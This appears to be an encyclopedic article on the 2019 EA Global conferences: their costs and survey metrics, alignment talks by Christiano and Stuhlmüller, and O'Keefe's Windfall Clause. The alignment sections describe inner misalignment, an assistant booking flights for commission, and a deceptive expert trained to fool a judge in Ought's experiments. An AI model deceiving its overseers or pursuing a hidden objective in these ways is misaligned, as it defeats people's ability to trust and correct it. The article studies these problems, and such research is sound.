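# EA Global 2019: the San Francisco and London conferences and their talks on AI and the long-term future

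## How the two conferences were run and what the organisers measured

People in the effective altruism (EA) movement try to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and they choose charities, careers and research topics accordingly. Many of them believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which is partly why EA Global included talks on AI and forecasting.

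The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2012. By 2019 it supported local groups, ran an online discussion site called the EA Forum, and organised EA Global, the movement's main conference series. The series began in 2015 with conferences in California, Oxford and Melbourne, all within a month, as CEA's Julia Wise recalls in the organisation's *10 years of EA Global* (2025). CEA chooses the speakers and attendees for EA Global but leaves both choices to local members at the smaller EAGx conferences, which it funds and advises. EAGx programmes are more introductory, and in 2019 people could attend without applying. The three held that year, in Boston, Stockholm and Sydney, drew about 670 people in total.

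### Admission and programme

EA Global San Francisco ran from 21 to 23 June 2019 at Bespoke Events, in the Westfield Center on Market Street. CEA announced the London conference for 18–20 October at The Brewery.

Both conferences required an application. On the San Francisco page of the EA Global site, CEA described the intended audience as community members who already understood effective altruism well and wanted new skills, contacts, harder problems or a new job. It advised newcomers to try a local group first. CEA said it wanted to give the San Francisco places to those who would gain the most. For London, it looked for those "most able to help each other pursue their goals" (*Applications for EA Global*, 2019). The London criterion favours people with something to offer, which suits the organisers' strong interest in who met whom.

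London tickets cost £299 until the end of July and £399 after that, with discount codes for anyone who needed them. When a Forum reader asked why the price had gone up, the organisers replied that the new price was closer to the real cost of the event. They encouraged people to use the discounts, even those who could afford a ticket but preferred to donate the money. London's ticket sales averaged about $214 per person, against an early-bird price of roughly $370 at that summer's exchange rate, so many people evidently used a discount or came free.

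San Francisco opened with registration and a reception on Friday evening. Saturday and Sunday were full days of talks, workshops, meetups and office hours, when attendees could bring questions to a speaker or an organisation's staff. Both conferences also had a career fair. CEA filmed talks and put them online afterwards, so experienced attendees told newcomers to spend the weekend meeting people instead. In *Reflections on EA Global London 2019*, Mrinank Sharma says he followed that advice at his first conference and found the one-to-one meetings the most useful part. In the Forum thread *Best thing at EAG SF 2019*, one attendee said they had gone to only one talk besides the opening and closing sessions and planned to go to none the next year. Another said a meeting booked through the conference app had shown them how an old idea could fit into a line of AI alignment research. These accounts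 come from people who enjoyed the conferences enough to write about them, but they match what CEA was aiming for.

### Attendance and costs

Most of the figures below come from the appendix to the Centre for Effective Altruism's review of 2019. The per-person costs, the products and the survey response rates were calculated from its numbers.

| | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | about 500 | about 560 |
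| Direct cost | $330,000 | $390,000 |
| Ticket sales | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Direct cost per attendee | $660 | $696 |
| Cost per attendee after ticket sales | $420 | $482 |
| New contacts per attendee | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Attendees × new contacts | 3,600 | 5,376 |
| Estimated survey responses | 287 (57%) | 378 (68%) |
| Felt welcome | 87% | 92% |
| Found others open to new ideas | 69% | 77% |
| Found others humble | not asked | 69% |
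| Women among speakers | 36% | 51% |
| People of colour among speakers | 25% | 28% |

About a third of the money went on the venue and another third on food and drink. The rest paid for items such as audio-visual work, video recording, and speakers' travel and lodging. These figures exclude the pay of CEA's events staff.

The appendix figures are probably still too low. They add up to $720,000, but the budget table in the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) main review put EA Global's 2019 cost at $890,915, or about $840 per attendee and a little over $600 after ticket sales. CEA does not reconcile the two totals. The appendix omits full-time event contractors, which may account for some of the gap, and CEA warned there that its breakdown was only roughly right because it had no project-level spending codes in 2019. On either total, the 2019 conferences appear to have cost much less per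 attendee than later ones. CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024) gives a gross cost per attendee of about $2,000 in 2023 and about $1,600 in 2024.

### Counting connections

CEA asked attendees how many new people they could now approach for a favour. The average answer was 7.2 in San Francisco and 9.6 in London. CEA later based its core metric for events on this question, multiplying the average answer by the number of attendees to get a total number of "connections". CEA's total for 2019 is 8,938. The rounded figures give 8,976, presumably because CEA used exact attendance numbers. Based on the larger budget figure, each connection cost about $100 before ticket sales. The method counts a pair twice if each person includes the other.

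The reliability of the total depends on who filled in the survey. The appendix gives no response rates, but readers can estimate the number of respondents wherever the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) printed a percentage next to a head count. In London, 261 people were 69% of those who answered the question about humility, which implies about 378 respondents. The question about openness gives almost the same number (292 people, 77%). In San Francisco, 198 people were 69% of those who answered, which implies about 287 respondents. Both estimates fit the range of 200 to 400 responses per conference that CEA mentioned elsewhere.

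Response rates of 57% and 68% are decent for a conference survey, but the people who answered were likely the most involved attendees, who probably also met more people. CEA later acknowledged that its method overestimates connections for this reason. If everyone who skipped the survey made no new contacts, the 2019 total would be about 5,700 instead of 9,000. The true figure is presumably between the two, provided the respondents judged their own contacts correctly. The bias is less likely to explain London's lead over San Francisco, since London's higher response rate left less room for it.

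None of this measures how useful the contacts were. An attendee who feels able to ask a new contact for a favour when the conference ends may never ask, and some of these people would have met anyway.

The figures for plan changes have the same problem. About 350 attendees across the two conferences reported a minor change of plan and about 50 a major one. If those are raw counts, roughly half of the respondents reported a minor change and one in thirteen a major one. CEA told readers to view the numbers sceptically. They record what people intended just after an exciting weekend, so a follow-up survey six to twelve months later, of the kind CEA ran for its smaller outreach retreats, would be better evidence. In a later Forum thread, *How much do EAGs cost and why*, an organiser said the ideal measure was something like changes of plan per dollar, adjusted for impact, but that the team mostly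 tracked connections, attendance and other things that were easy to count.

The number of meetings is uncertain. CEA estimated that the conferences led to more than 2,000 in-person meetings, about two per attendee, and called this a lower bound. The conference apps recorded far fewer, about 880. To compare apps, CEA used Grip in San Francisco and Whova in London. The body of its appendix reports about 510 meetings through Grip and 370 through Whova, but a footnote gives 370 for San Francisco and 510 for London. The total is the same either way, but which app recorded more meetings depends on which version is right.

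### Satisfaction

CEA compared events using the Net Promoter Score (NPS), a measure that companies developed to track customer satisfaction. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the event. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it runs from −100 to 100. People who answer 7 or 8 count only towards the total number of respondents. CEA cited a large dataset in which the median company scores 44 and the top quarter score 72 or more.

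CEA's appendix reports only how each conference's overall score compared with those of earlier events. San Francisco's was slightly lower, and London's was slightly higher, the best of any EA Global up to then.

CEA did publish scores for two small schemes that matched attendees with each other, and these were less favourable. In the Fellowship program, "ambassadors" with long experience in the movement met a few "fellows" who shared a professional interest, such as biosecurity. CEA had tried something similar in London in 2018, and the volunteers who held the meetings scored it −21. CEA attributed this to poor preparation and the main coordinator falling ill. In San Francisco, 10 ambassadors scored the new version 43 and 35 fellows scored it 46. CEA then doubled the size of the scheme for London 2019, where the scores fell to −8 among 23 ambassadors and 33 among 83 fellows. CEA responded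 by giving ambassadors more say in whom they met.

At most 23 ambassadors answered, so a score of −8 means that unhappy ambassadors outnumbered enthusiastic ones by only one or two. Still, the score fell from 43 while the scheme was growing, which suggests that the matching did not scale, and the ambassadors were the people whose time was hardest to replace. The Guides scheme, which paired first-time attendees with returning ones, also did worse in London, scoring 0 among first-timers and 10 among their guides, compared with 33 in San Francisco. CEA concluded that matching people on the spot had not worked.

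### What attendees complained about

Some attendees thought the food and venue too lavish for a movement built on helping people in desperate need. One London attendee wanted "a more humble menu and venue", while granting that the good food and venue created a pleasant atmosphere. In response, CEA decided only to stop serving sparkling wine at the main event. The wine cost about the same as other drinks, but CEA worried that it signalled the wrong values. Years later, CEA made larger cuts to save money, dropping the Saturday and Sunday dinners and reducing snacks.

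Others doubted that the movement was open to argument. An employee of one EA organisation could not remember seeing anyone change their mind. Another participant complained that senior figures had put so little in their app profiles that they seemed inaccessible. CEA planned to keep calling speakers before each event to urge them to show their reasoning and admit uncertainty. The London career fair was noisy, so CEA intended to work on the acoustics and perhaps rent more space.

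The most serious complaints concerned diversity. A woman of colour said she was the only one in room after room in San Francisco, and noticed that many more minority people were working at the event than attending it. A senior charity employee who feared that all the speakers would be men wrote to the organisers and got no answer. She attended after they added women to the speakers' page, and was glad she did.

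Women made up 51% of speakers in London and 36% in San Francisco, compared with 29% of respondents to the effective altruism movement's own 2018 survey. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Summary of Core Feedback Collected by CEA in Spring/Summer 2019* describes the speakers as roughly balanced by gender, which fits London but not San Francisco. People of colour made up 28% of speakers in London and 25% in San Francisco, compared with 22% of survey respondents. Without the number of speakers, it is impossible to tell whether the three-point gap in San Francisco is meaningful.

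CEA added meetups for people of colour, LGBTQ attendees and people in mid or late career, and it considered demographic diversity as one of many factors in admissions. It didn't ask about demographics in the post-event survey until the London conference, where attendees from underrepresented groups gave scores as high as everyone else's or higher. There is therefore no such comparison for San Francisco, where the sharpest complaint arose.

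### Growth since 2019

CEA held EA Global in London again in October 2021, with about 900 people attending in person and 630 online. It called the event its best yet and "probably more valuable than all events we ran in 2019 (combined)". The number of new connections supports that, at about 10,700 in one weekend compared with 8,938 in all of 2019. But in-person attendees reported 10.2 new contacts each, only slightly more than the 9.6 at London 2019, so most of the increase came from higher attendance. One attendee objected that larger events make it harder for experienced people to find useful conversations, because they must sift through more newcomers. A member of CEA's events team largely agreed that the count misses quality, and said the team was looking for a way to measure which connections led to useful outcomes. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*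 (2026), engagement with most of CEA's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024 and recovered in 2025, when 2,943 people attended at least one EA Global, up from 2,294 the year before.

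## The AI alignment talks: Christiano's map of the problem and Stuhlmüller's experiments

Two of the 2019 talks dealt with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Paul Christiano, speaking in San Francisco, gave an overview of the whole problem, and Andreas Stuhlmüller described experiments on one part of it. Christiano worked on OpenAI's safety team and, as Bergal noted in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (2019), was a board member of Ought, the research organisation Stuhlmüller had founded. Christiano's own research assumed that people can answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, and Ought was testing that assumption.

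### Christiano's tree

Christiano built his talk, "Current work in AI alignment", around a tree of problems that he drew on a single slide. He posted the slide on the discussion site LessWrong that October, as paulfchristiano (2019), in *AI alignment landscape*, and remarked that he often wished people were clearer about some of these distinctions. In simplified form, the tree is:

- Make AI go well
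  - Make AI competent
  - Cope with the impacts of AI
  - Make AI aligned
    - Pay the alignment tax
    - Reduce the alignment tax
      - Advance algorithms that are easy to align
      - Make existing algorithms alignable (planning, deduction, learning)
        - Inner alignment
        - Outer alignment
          - Learn from a teacher
          - Go beyond any teacher

Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, which he calls intent alignment. An AI system is aligned with its operators if it is trying to do what they want, whether or not it succeeds. A travel assistant that misunderstands a request and books a flight to the wrong Portland is aligned but not very competent. One that understands the request perfectly but books whichever flight pays it the highest commission is not aligned, though it is competent. Teaching the first assistant more geography would make it more competent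 but not more aligned.

"Coping with impacts" covers the problems that remain even if AI systems are aligned and competent. Such systems could still put many people out of work or help an operator start a war. Most of what people call AI policy or governance falls into this category.

Christiano described intent alignment as perhaps the minimum to ask of an AI system: "at least it is trying". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he thought it was reasonable to compare a misaligned system to a bad employee. But if the system's goal was to make paperclips and humanity's was to flourish, he said, the future would be some compromise between the two. If AI systems were far more competent than people, that compromise might be almost all paperclips.

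### The alignment tax

Christiano divided alignment work by what it does about the alignment tax, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry cites this talk as the earliest recorded use of the phrase, though Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page lists developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as forms the tax can take. It also describes two extremes, one where there is no tax and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and one where the tax is so high that an aligned system is useless and the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

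One way to deal with the tax is to get developers to pay it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry mentions persuading individual developers and helping groups of them to coordinate. Several firms might agree, for example, not to release a system until it has passed certain tests. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* explains that firms have a reason to refuse, because before a launch the danger of a rival getting there first is more vivid than a failure that may never happen. In hindsight, Microsoft, Amazon and YouTube probably wish they had been more cautious, if only to avoid the bad publicity.

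The other way is to make the tax smaller through technical research, which Christiano further divided into two approaches. Researchers can take a kind of algorithm that is already easy to align, perhaps because people can read its beliefs and see how it makes decisions, and improve it until it competes with the alternatives. Or they can take the algorithms that already work best and find ways to align them.

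Later researchers took up the term. Askell and colleagues reported in 2021 that larger language models did not incur significant alignment taxes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted a training method with no tax, because a tax gives people a reason to use unaligned but more capable models. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and recommends looking for methods that make a system both safer and more capable, since developers under competitive pressure would adopt those anyway. The tax may not stay low for later models, though. Current methods rely on people judging a model's output, so the tax could jump once models do work that people cannot judge.

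### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano distinguished algorithms for planning, deduction and learning, and spent most of his time on learning. A learning system can become misaligned in two ways.

Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want. In his own talk, Stuhlmüller gave Facebook's feed as an example of getting this wrong, because it maximises the attention users spend on it instead of the value they get from it. Even a system that pursues this objective perfectly does not do what people want.

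Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues the objective, including in situations it did not encounter in training. A common example is a program that learns to solve mazes in which a red arrow always marks the exit. The objective is fine, since the program is rewarded for reaching the exit. But the program may have learned to head for red arrows, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Christiano mentioned three techniques that might help: adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke failures), tools for seeing inside a system, and methods for formally verifying its behaviour.

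Christiano further divided outer alignment into easier and harder cases. In the easier cases, a teacher understands the task, and the system can imitate the teacher, learn from the teacher's feedback, or work out what the teacher values and pursue that. In the harder cases, the system should make decisions that no person could make or check. It might extrapolate from what it learned in easier cases, but learning algorithms have performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. It might also infer what people really want from what they do, but this requires a theory of how people make mistakes, which can itself be wrong. He preferred to build a better teacher.

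Christiano placed his own work here, and the highlighted boxes on the slide mark where he spent most of his time. His main project was amplification, which starts with a group of people who answer a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones. An AI system learns to imitate the group's answers. Copies of that system then answer the smaller questions, so the group can handle harder ones, and the next AI system learns from that stronger group. A related proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

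### Responses to the tree

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley who wrote the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, commented at length under Christiano's post. He noted that Christiano had applied the tax only to alignment. Shah expected that coping with AI's impacts would also take extra work, though perhaps not technical work, and guessed that Christiano had left this out for lack of space.

Shah broadly agreed that alignment was the main technical problem. He reasoned that a system with the right motives will hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so it matters less if its abilities are unreliable. That seems right, but the system needs competence to recognise which actions are irreversible.

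Shah also pointed out that policy work appears in two places on the tree, under paying the tax and under coping with impacts, and that the same effort can serve both. He gave the example of that year's concern over publishing OpenAI's language model GPT-2. That concern had helped researchers develop ways to detect machine-written text and coordinate on when not to release a model.

Shah's main doubt was that the tree's division of the problem might suit powerful deductive systems less well. The upper levels do not depend on how an AI system works, and learning comes in only at the fourth level. He also wanted researchers to describe more concretely what powerful AI might look like. Nobody replied to these points under the post, where the only other comments were about a link to the video.

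Andrew Critch and David Krueger later raised a different worry, that AI systems each aligned with their own operator could still cause a disaster through their interactions. Christiano agreed that aligning AI would leave many important problems unsolved, and this one falls under coping with impacts on his tree. The disagreement is mostly about priorities. Shah thought that courts, governments and regulators were better placed than technical researchers to handle conflicts between many parties. He saw aligning one system with one person as a clear problem that researchers could start on early.

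The term "intent alignment" caught on. Steinhardt (2023) used it in *Aligning Massive Models* to mean getting a system to follow its designer's intended goals, and credited Christiano with the phrase. The split between outer and inner alignment has been more controversial. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that a good outcome does not require a system to pursue its training objective exactly, and that achieving that match might be harder than the whole original problem. Similarly, a parent can raise a kind child without first defining kindness perfectly and then getting the child to care about nothing else.

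The same essay quotes Christiano saying that one generally cannot look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner. He used the terms mainly for a two-step strategy in which developers first find a good enough objective and then get the system to pursue it. On that reading, the split describes one plan for alignment, and someone with a different plan may not need it. The split is still a common way to teach the subject. For example, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a reading group at MIT, has one unit on outer alignment and one on inner alignment.

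### Stuhlmüller's problem: experts who care only about their score

Stuhlmüller's talk, which Ought described as an update on the core problem it was trying to solve, belongs to the "better teacher" part of the tree.

Stuhlmüller began with the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Many experts could help, and perhaps machine learning systems could too. He then supposed that none of them cared about this person and that each tried only to get the highest possible score for its answer, whether a payment or a training reward. He asked whether some way of arranging the conversation could make such experts as helpful as ones who did care.

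Many tasks have results that anyone can check, such as who won a game of Go or whether a company's revenue rose, so the asker can pay for results. Stuhlmüller was interested in open-ended tasks, such as designing a great board game or finding a book that will help someone, where much of the difficulty is in defining success. People already have this problem when they hire others. Someone who funds a university to find the best cancer treatment gets researchers who also want to look impressive and collect citations.

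The asker cannot just check the results. If the question is which charity to support, the effects may take ten years or more to appear and still be hard to interpret. Checking the expert's reasoning is also hard, because the expert knows more than the asker. In the surgery case, an expert might answer that the risks outweigh the benefits, or that the operation will pay for itself within ten years, and both answers sound sensible.

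Some answers are easier to check. If two experts summarise the considerations raised in the ten most relevant Reddit posts about the surgery, the asker can read the posts and see who did it better. Stuhlmüller's proposal, factored evaluation, breaks the task of judging a hard answer into smaller questions until the answer to each is this easy to check. If the experts have a reason to answer the small questions well, the asker can use those answers to score slightly larger questions, and so on up to the original question.

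### Project Habakkuk, question by question

To test this with a knowledge gap it could control, Ought had some people read an article that others had not seen. Stuhlmüller's demonstration used the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. Two experts have read the article, but the judge has not. One expert is told to be as accurate and honest as possible. The other tries to trick the judge with answers that sound plausible but any reader of the full article would recognise as wrong.

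The judge first asks whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One expert says no, because the approach had fundamental problems, while the other says it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Either answer could seem true to someone who has never heard of pykrete.

So the judge asks for the best argument that the project could have worked. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that a boat can be built out of pykrete. (The transcript's editors attached the question to the opposite answer, but the reply makes sense only as an argument that the project could have worked.)

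The judge then asks how strong that argument is. One answer is that it is strong, and the other is that certain claims refute it. The judge cannot settle this directly either, but can ask narrower questions about one of those claims. The claim is that the *MythBusters* team did not think pykrete would work at scale. The judge first asks whether this would refute the argument if it were true, and the answer is yes. The judge then asks whether it is true.

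Both experts must now quote the article. One quotes a passage about the team finding pykrete bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying that the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier, which plainly answers the question. The judge can then work back up the chain of arguments. The claim is true and defeats the argument from the boat, so the case for "could have worked" loses its best support, and the judge picks the honest answer without having read the article.

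An audience member asked what motivated the experts to give the right answer. Stuhlmüller replied that the deceptive expert earned a reward for fooling the judge, but that for the time being Ought relied on the honest one "just doing the right thing". This is a large gap, because his original problem was how to get honest answers from experts who care only about their score. The experiments could show whether judges recognise honest answers when someone supplies them, but not whether an expert chasing points would choose to be honest.

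Stuhlmüller said it had taken about six months to find a worthwhile experiment. He did not claim that the method worked, but he hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" on limited sets of questions within the next year or so.

### The test on film reviews

By October 2019 Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. It published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. For the experiment, Ought (2020) asked an expert to read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it whose truth or falsehood was at least 90% certain, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using smaller claims and quotes from the review. A second expert added rebuttals consisting only of quotes.

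Each judge saw only one step of the argument, a stricter limit than in most versions of debate, where the judge sees the whole exchange. Some judged whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the main one, and others judged whether the quotes supported one of the smaller claims. At least four people rated each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought also ran two simpler versions for comparison. Judges saw only the claim in one and the claim with quotes in the other. The experiment produced 2,722 judgments on about 50 arguments.

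| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, smaller claims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| All claims judged correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and the full version accepted only one, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. The table makes the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

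With the best pass mark for the full version, a claim failed if almost any judge rated a step below 23%, which in effect meant trusting the most sceptical judge. This helped because the judges tended to rate even false claims as more likely true than not. When Ought instead required the 25th-percentile rating of each step to exceed 50%, only 59% of the verdicts were right, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Ought also acknowledged that the results did not show whether adding smaller claims was better than showing quotes alone.

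At that 50% pass mark, Ought counted nine false claims that got through. In eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight a single step was too complicated. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, since one character is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character quote.

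True claims failed for a similar reason. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing a film's scenes without saying that the film is good, so no single sentence shows that the critic liked it. Of the 12 true claims that were rejected, six failed partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous, and eight partly because the experts who built the arguments made mistakes.

The Habakkuk example avoided this difficulty because the deciding fact was in one short passage. Advice on laser eye surgery would presumably be more like the film reviews. Ought proposed longer arguments, simpler steps and rebuttals in the second expert's own words, but had not yet tried any of them.

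### What came after

By January 2020, Ought had an exploratory result rather than the conclusive one Stuhlmüller had hoped for. Evans, one of the researchers, stressed that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to find out whether amplification, debate and similar schemes could work. A commenter on his post later asked what had happened to the project and what that implied for such schemes, but got no reply.

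Ought moved from human participants to language models. It had already tried having models split up questions in 2019, with 30% accuracy on one set of complex questions. It later built the Interactive Composition Explorer, a program for breaking a language model's work into steps, and used it to assess the strength of evidence in randomised controlled trials. One exercise split up questions about a trial's use of placebos. These questions are closer to the surgery question than questions about a film review are, and they have the advantage that researchers are supposed to state the answers explicitly in the trial report.

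Larger organisations pursued the same aim. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI said it was improving its AI systems' ability to help people evaluate AI. Its goal was to build a system aligned enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. If the helper is itself optimising for a score, the person relying on it faces the same problem as Stuhlmüller's judge.

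## The AI governance talks: sharing AI profits, and China's AI development

Christiano's tree allowed for problems that remain even when AI systems are aligned. In San Francisco, Cullen O'Keefe spoke about one of these problems, which is who gets the money if advanced AI makes its developers extraordinarily rich. O'Keefe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had spent about a year on a proposal called the Windfall Clause. An AI firm that signs it makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Jeffrey Ding and Brian Tse, who also had ties to the institute, spoke about China.

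### Why firms should promise early

O'Keefe started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle, set out in the book *Superintelligence*, that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. He did not expect markets to bring this about. AI may lower the value of human labour, which could also stop poor countries from becoming richer by industrialising. The AI industry may also tend towards monopoly, because data and other inputs become more valuable the more of them a firm has. A firm without serious rivals can charge high prices and pass the money to its shareholders.

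O'Keefe thought the worry was plausible but did not predict any of this. He said people had wrongly forecast mass unemployment from new machines many times. In *The Windfall Clause*, the project's full report, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) added that economists disagree about how concentrated the industry will become. If AI systems prove hard to transfer between kinds of work, each industry might have its own monopoly, with no single firm dominating them all.

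The timing matters because a firm with a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning trillions gives up little in expectation by pledging a fifth of them. Once the windfall looks likely, its directors have a strong reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected people to negotiate more sensibly before some of them had become much richer than the rest.

### The windfall function

O'Keefe described a windfall as annual profits in the trillions of dollars, or more than 1% of world GDP. The windfall function sets how much a firm owes on its profits. Like income tax, it applies higher rates to the profits above each threshold. The table applies the illustrative rates from the 2020 report to a firm whose pre-tax profits equal 2% of world GDP, using a round figure of $120 trillion for world GDP, close to the current level.

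| Slice of annual profits | Rate | Profits in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world GDP | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 2% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The firm would owe about 10.5% of its profits, on top of its taxes. The 20% rate continues to apply to profits up to 10% of world GDP, and a 50% rate applies above that, though O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any firm earning so much.

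The thresholds rise with world GDP because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Its main purpose is to give the charities receiving the money time to set up their procedures while the sums are small. A firm that had paid for years would also struggle to argue in court that it had never meant to be bound.

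In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco, with profits of 0.129% of world GDP, would have owed anything. At least one AI developer has since passed the threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported pre-tax profits of about $120 billion for 2024, when the threshold was about $111 billion, and would have owed less than $100 million.

### Whether directors could legally sign

O'Keefe addressed how directors of an American company, who must act in the corporation's interests, could justify giving away $250 billion. He said that courts give directors wide discretion over charitable gifts, which can improve a firm's standing with the public, the government and its own staff. Shareholders had challenged corporate giving in seven cases, he said, and the courts had upheld it each time.

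Only two of the six modern cases listed in the 2020 report were contested cases about charitable gifts, and neither involved sums close to those in the table. Of the other four, two were "friendly suits", in which the parties were not really opponents, one concerned a baseball club's president who refused to schedule lucrative night games, and one concerned voluntary payments to a county government.

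The size of the payments matters because Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated, requires corporate gifts to be reasonable. Its courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative rates, payments exceed 10% of profits once profits pass about 1.9% of world GDP, and they reach 18% when profits are 10% of world GDP. Delaware's courts once approved a settlement that included a large gift to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was worth 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%, and the courts never decided which figure was right.

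O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argued that a court should consider the expected cost on the day of signing. They imagined a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they put the present cost at $649 million after discounting for the delay and the low odds. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. (Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, gives about $1.1 billion.) They compared the Clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable at the time and later earned him over $5.3 billion.

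This argument works well for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but the expected cost rises in proportion to that chance. If the chance were 10% instead of 1%, the same method would give an expected cost of about $6.5 billion. A company that tells investors it is about to transform the economy would also struggle to convince a judge that the odds were negligible.

### Objections to the Clause

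O'Keefe worried that signing would handicap the more benevolent firms. They would have less to reinvest after a windfall, and investors might prefer a rival that had not signed. He had some ideas for preventing this but did not know if they were enough. The main one in the 2020 report is to pay the charity in shares instead of cash. The firm could then raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim on its profits, so new investors would not bear the cost of the promise. But the more of these shares it issued, the less the charity's own shares would be worth. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives.

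*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a more hopeful answer, based on a mathematical model of firms competing to build transformative AI. Sharing the prize makes winning less valuable, which should give firms less reason to cut corners on safety. The paper concludes that while no firm has a clear lead, a well-designed clause can in theory guarantee full safety and raise firms' expected payoffs. That strengthens the case for signing early, though the result depends on each firm trusting the others to keep their promises.

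A firm that rich might ignore the contract. O'Keefe suggested basing the Clause in a country with strong courts and enough police to enforce it, but he did not expect his project to solve the problem. He pointed out that everyone has an interest in keeping such companies under the law, with or without a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues later suggested making the firm pay the charity's legal fees and giving the charity access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

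A firm could also avoid most of its obligation without defying a court. Suppose it sells its technology for $1 trillion a few years before the breakthrough. If world GDP is $120 trillion, that price is below the 1% threshold, so the firm owes only $8.8 billion even if the whole price counts as profit. The buyer, which never signed the Clause, owes nothing on the trillions it later earns. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that no sensible firm would sell for less than the technology was worth, and that the Clause would apply to the proceeds. That reply holds if everyone already knows what the technology is worth. But before the breakthrough, the price would reflect the chance of failure, so most or all of it could fall in the lower brackets.

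If the contract forbade such a sale, the charity could sue, but it might not recover much. English courts, for example, estimate the value of a lost chance and award nothing for one they consider too speculative. A judge who doubted that AI would ever produce a windfall might award little. The courts can order a firm to do what it promised, but they usually refuse if money would be an adequate remedy, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent buyer. So breaking the promise could cost the firm less than keeping it. Paying in a special class of shares might help, because the charity could not buy a substitute elsewhere.

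The moderator of O'Keefe's session asked whether governments should hold the money instead. O'Keefe thought that charities generally spend money more effectively than governments, which favour their own voters, whereas the Clause aims to benefit people everywhere. He still wanted governments to have a say. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference paper, grants that taxation might be better overall but argues that a clause is easier to start, because its supporters need to persuade only individual firms and not a political majority. Governments could still tax the windfall, and the clause's drafters could reduce what a firm owed if the combined burden became too heavy. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the Clause as a middle-ground approach for cases where taxation may fall short.

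O'Keefe himself asked whether market value would be a better measure than profits. Market value better reflects what a firm will earn in the long run, and executives cannot easily push it down without angering shareholders. However, a firm can be worth a great deal while losing money, and it would then owe cash it did not have. Paying in shares would avoid that problem too.

O'Keefe also left open who would spend the money. The 2020 report suggests electing some of the decision-makers or giving international organisations a role, but it also suggests giving firms some influence so that they are willing to sign. *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that a chief executive who expects to direct a vast fortune has one more reason to want to win the AI race. A board would probably stop a chief executive from spending the money on yachts, but might let them choose between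 an opera house and a malaria charity. Many technology companies have weak boards, sometimes because the founders hold shares with extra votes.

### What became of the proposal

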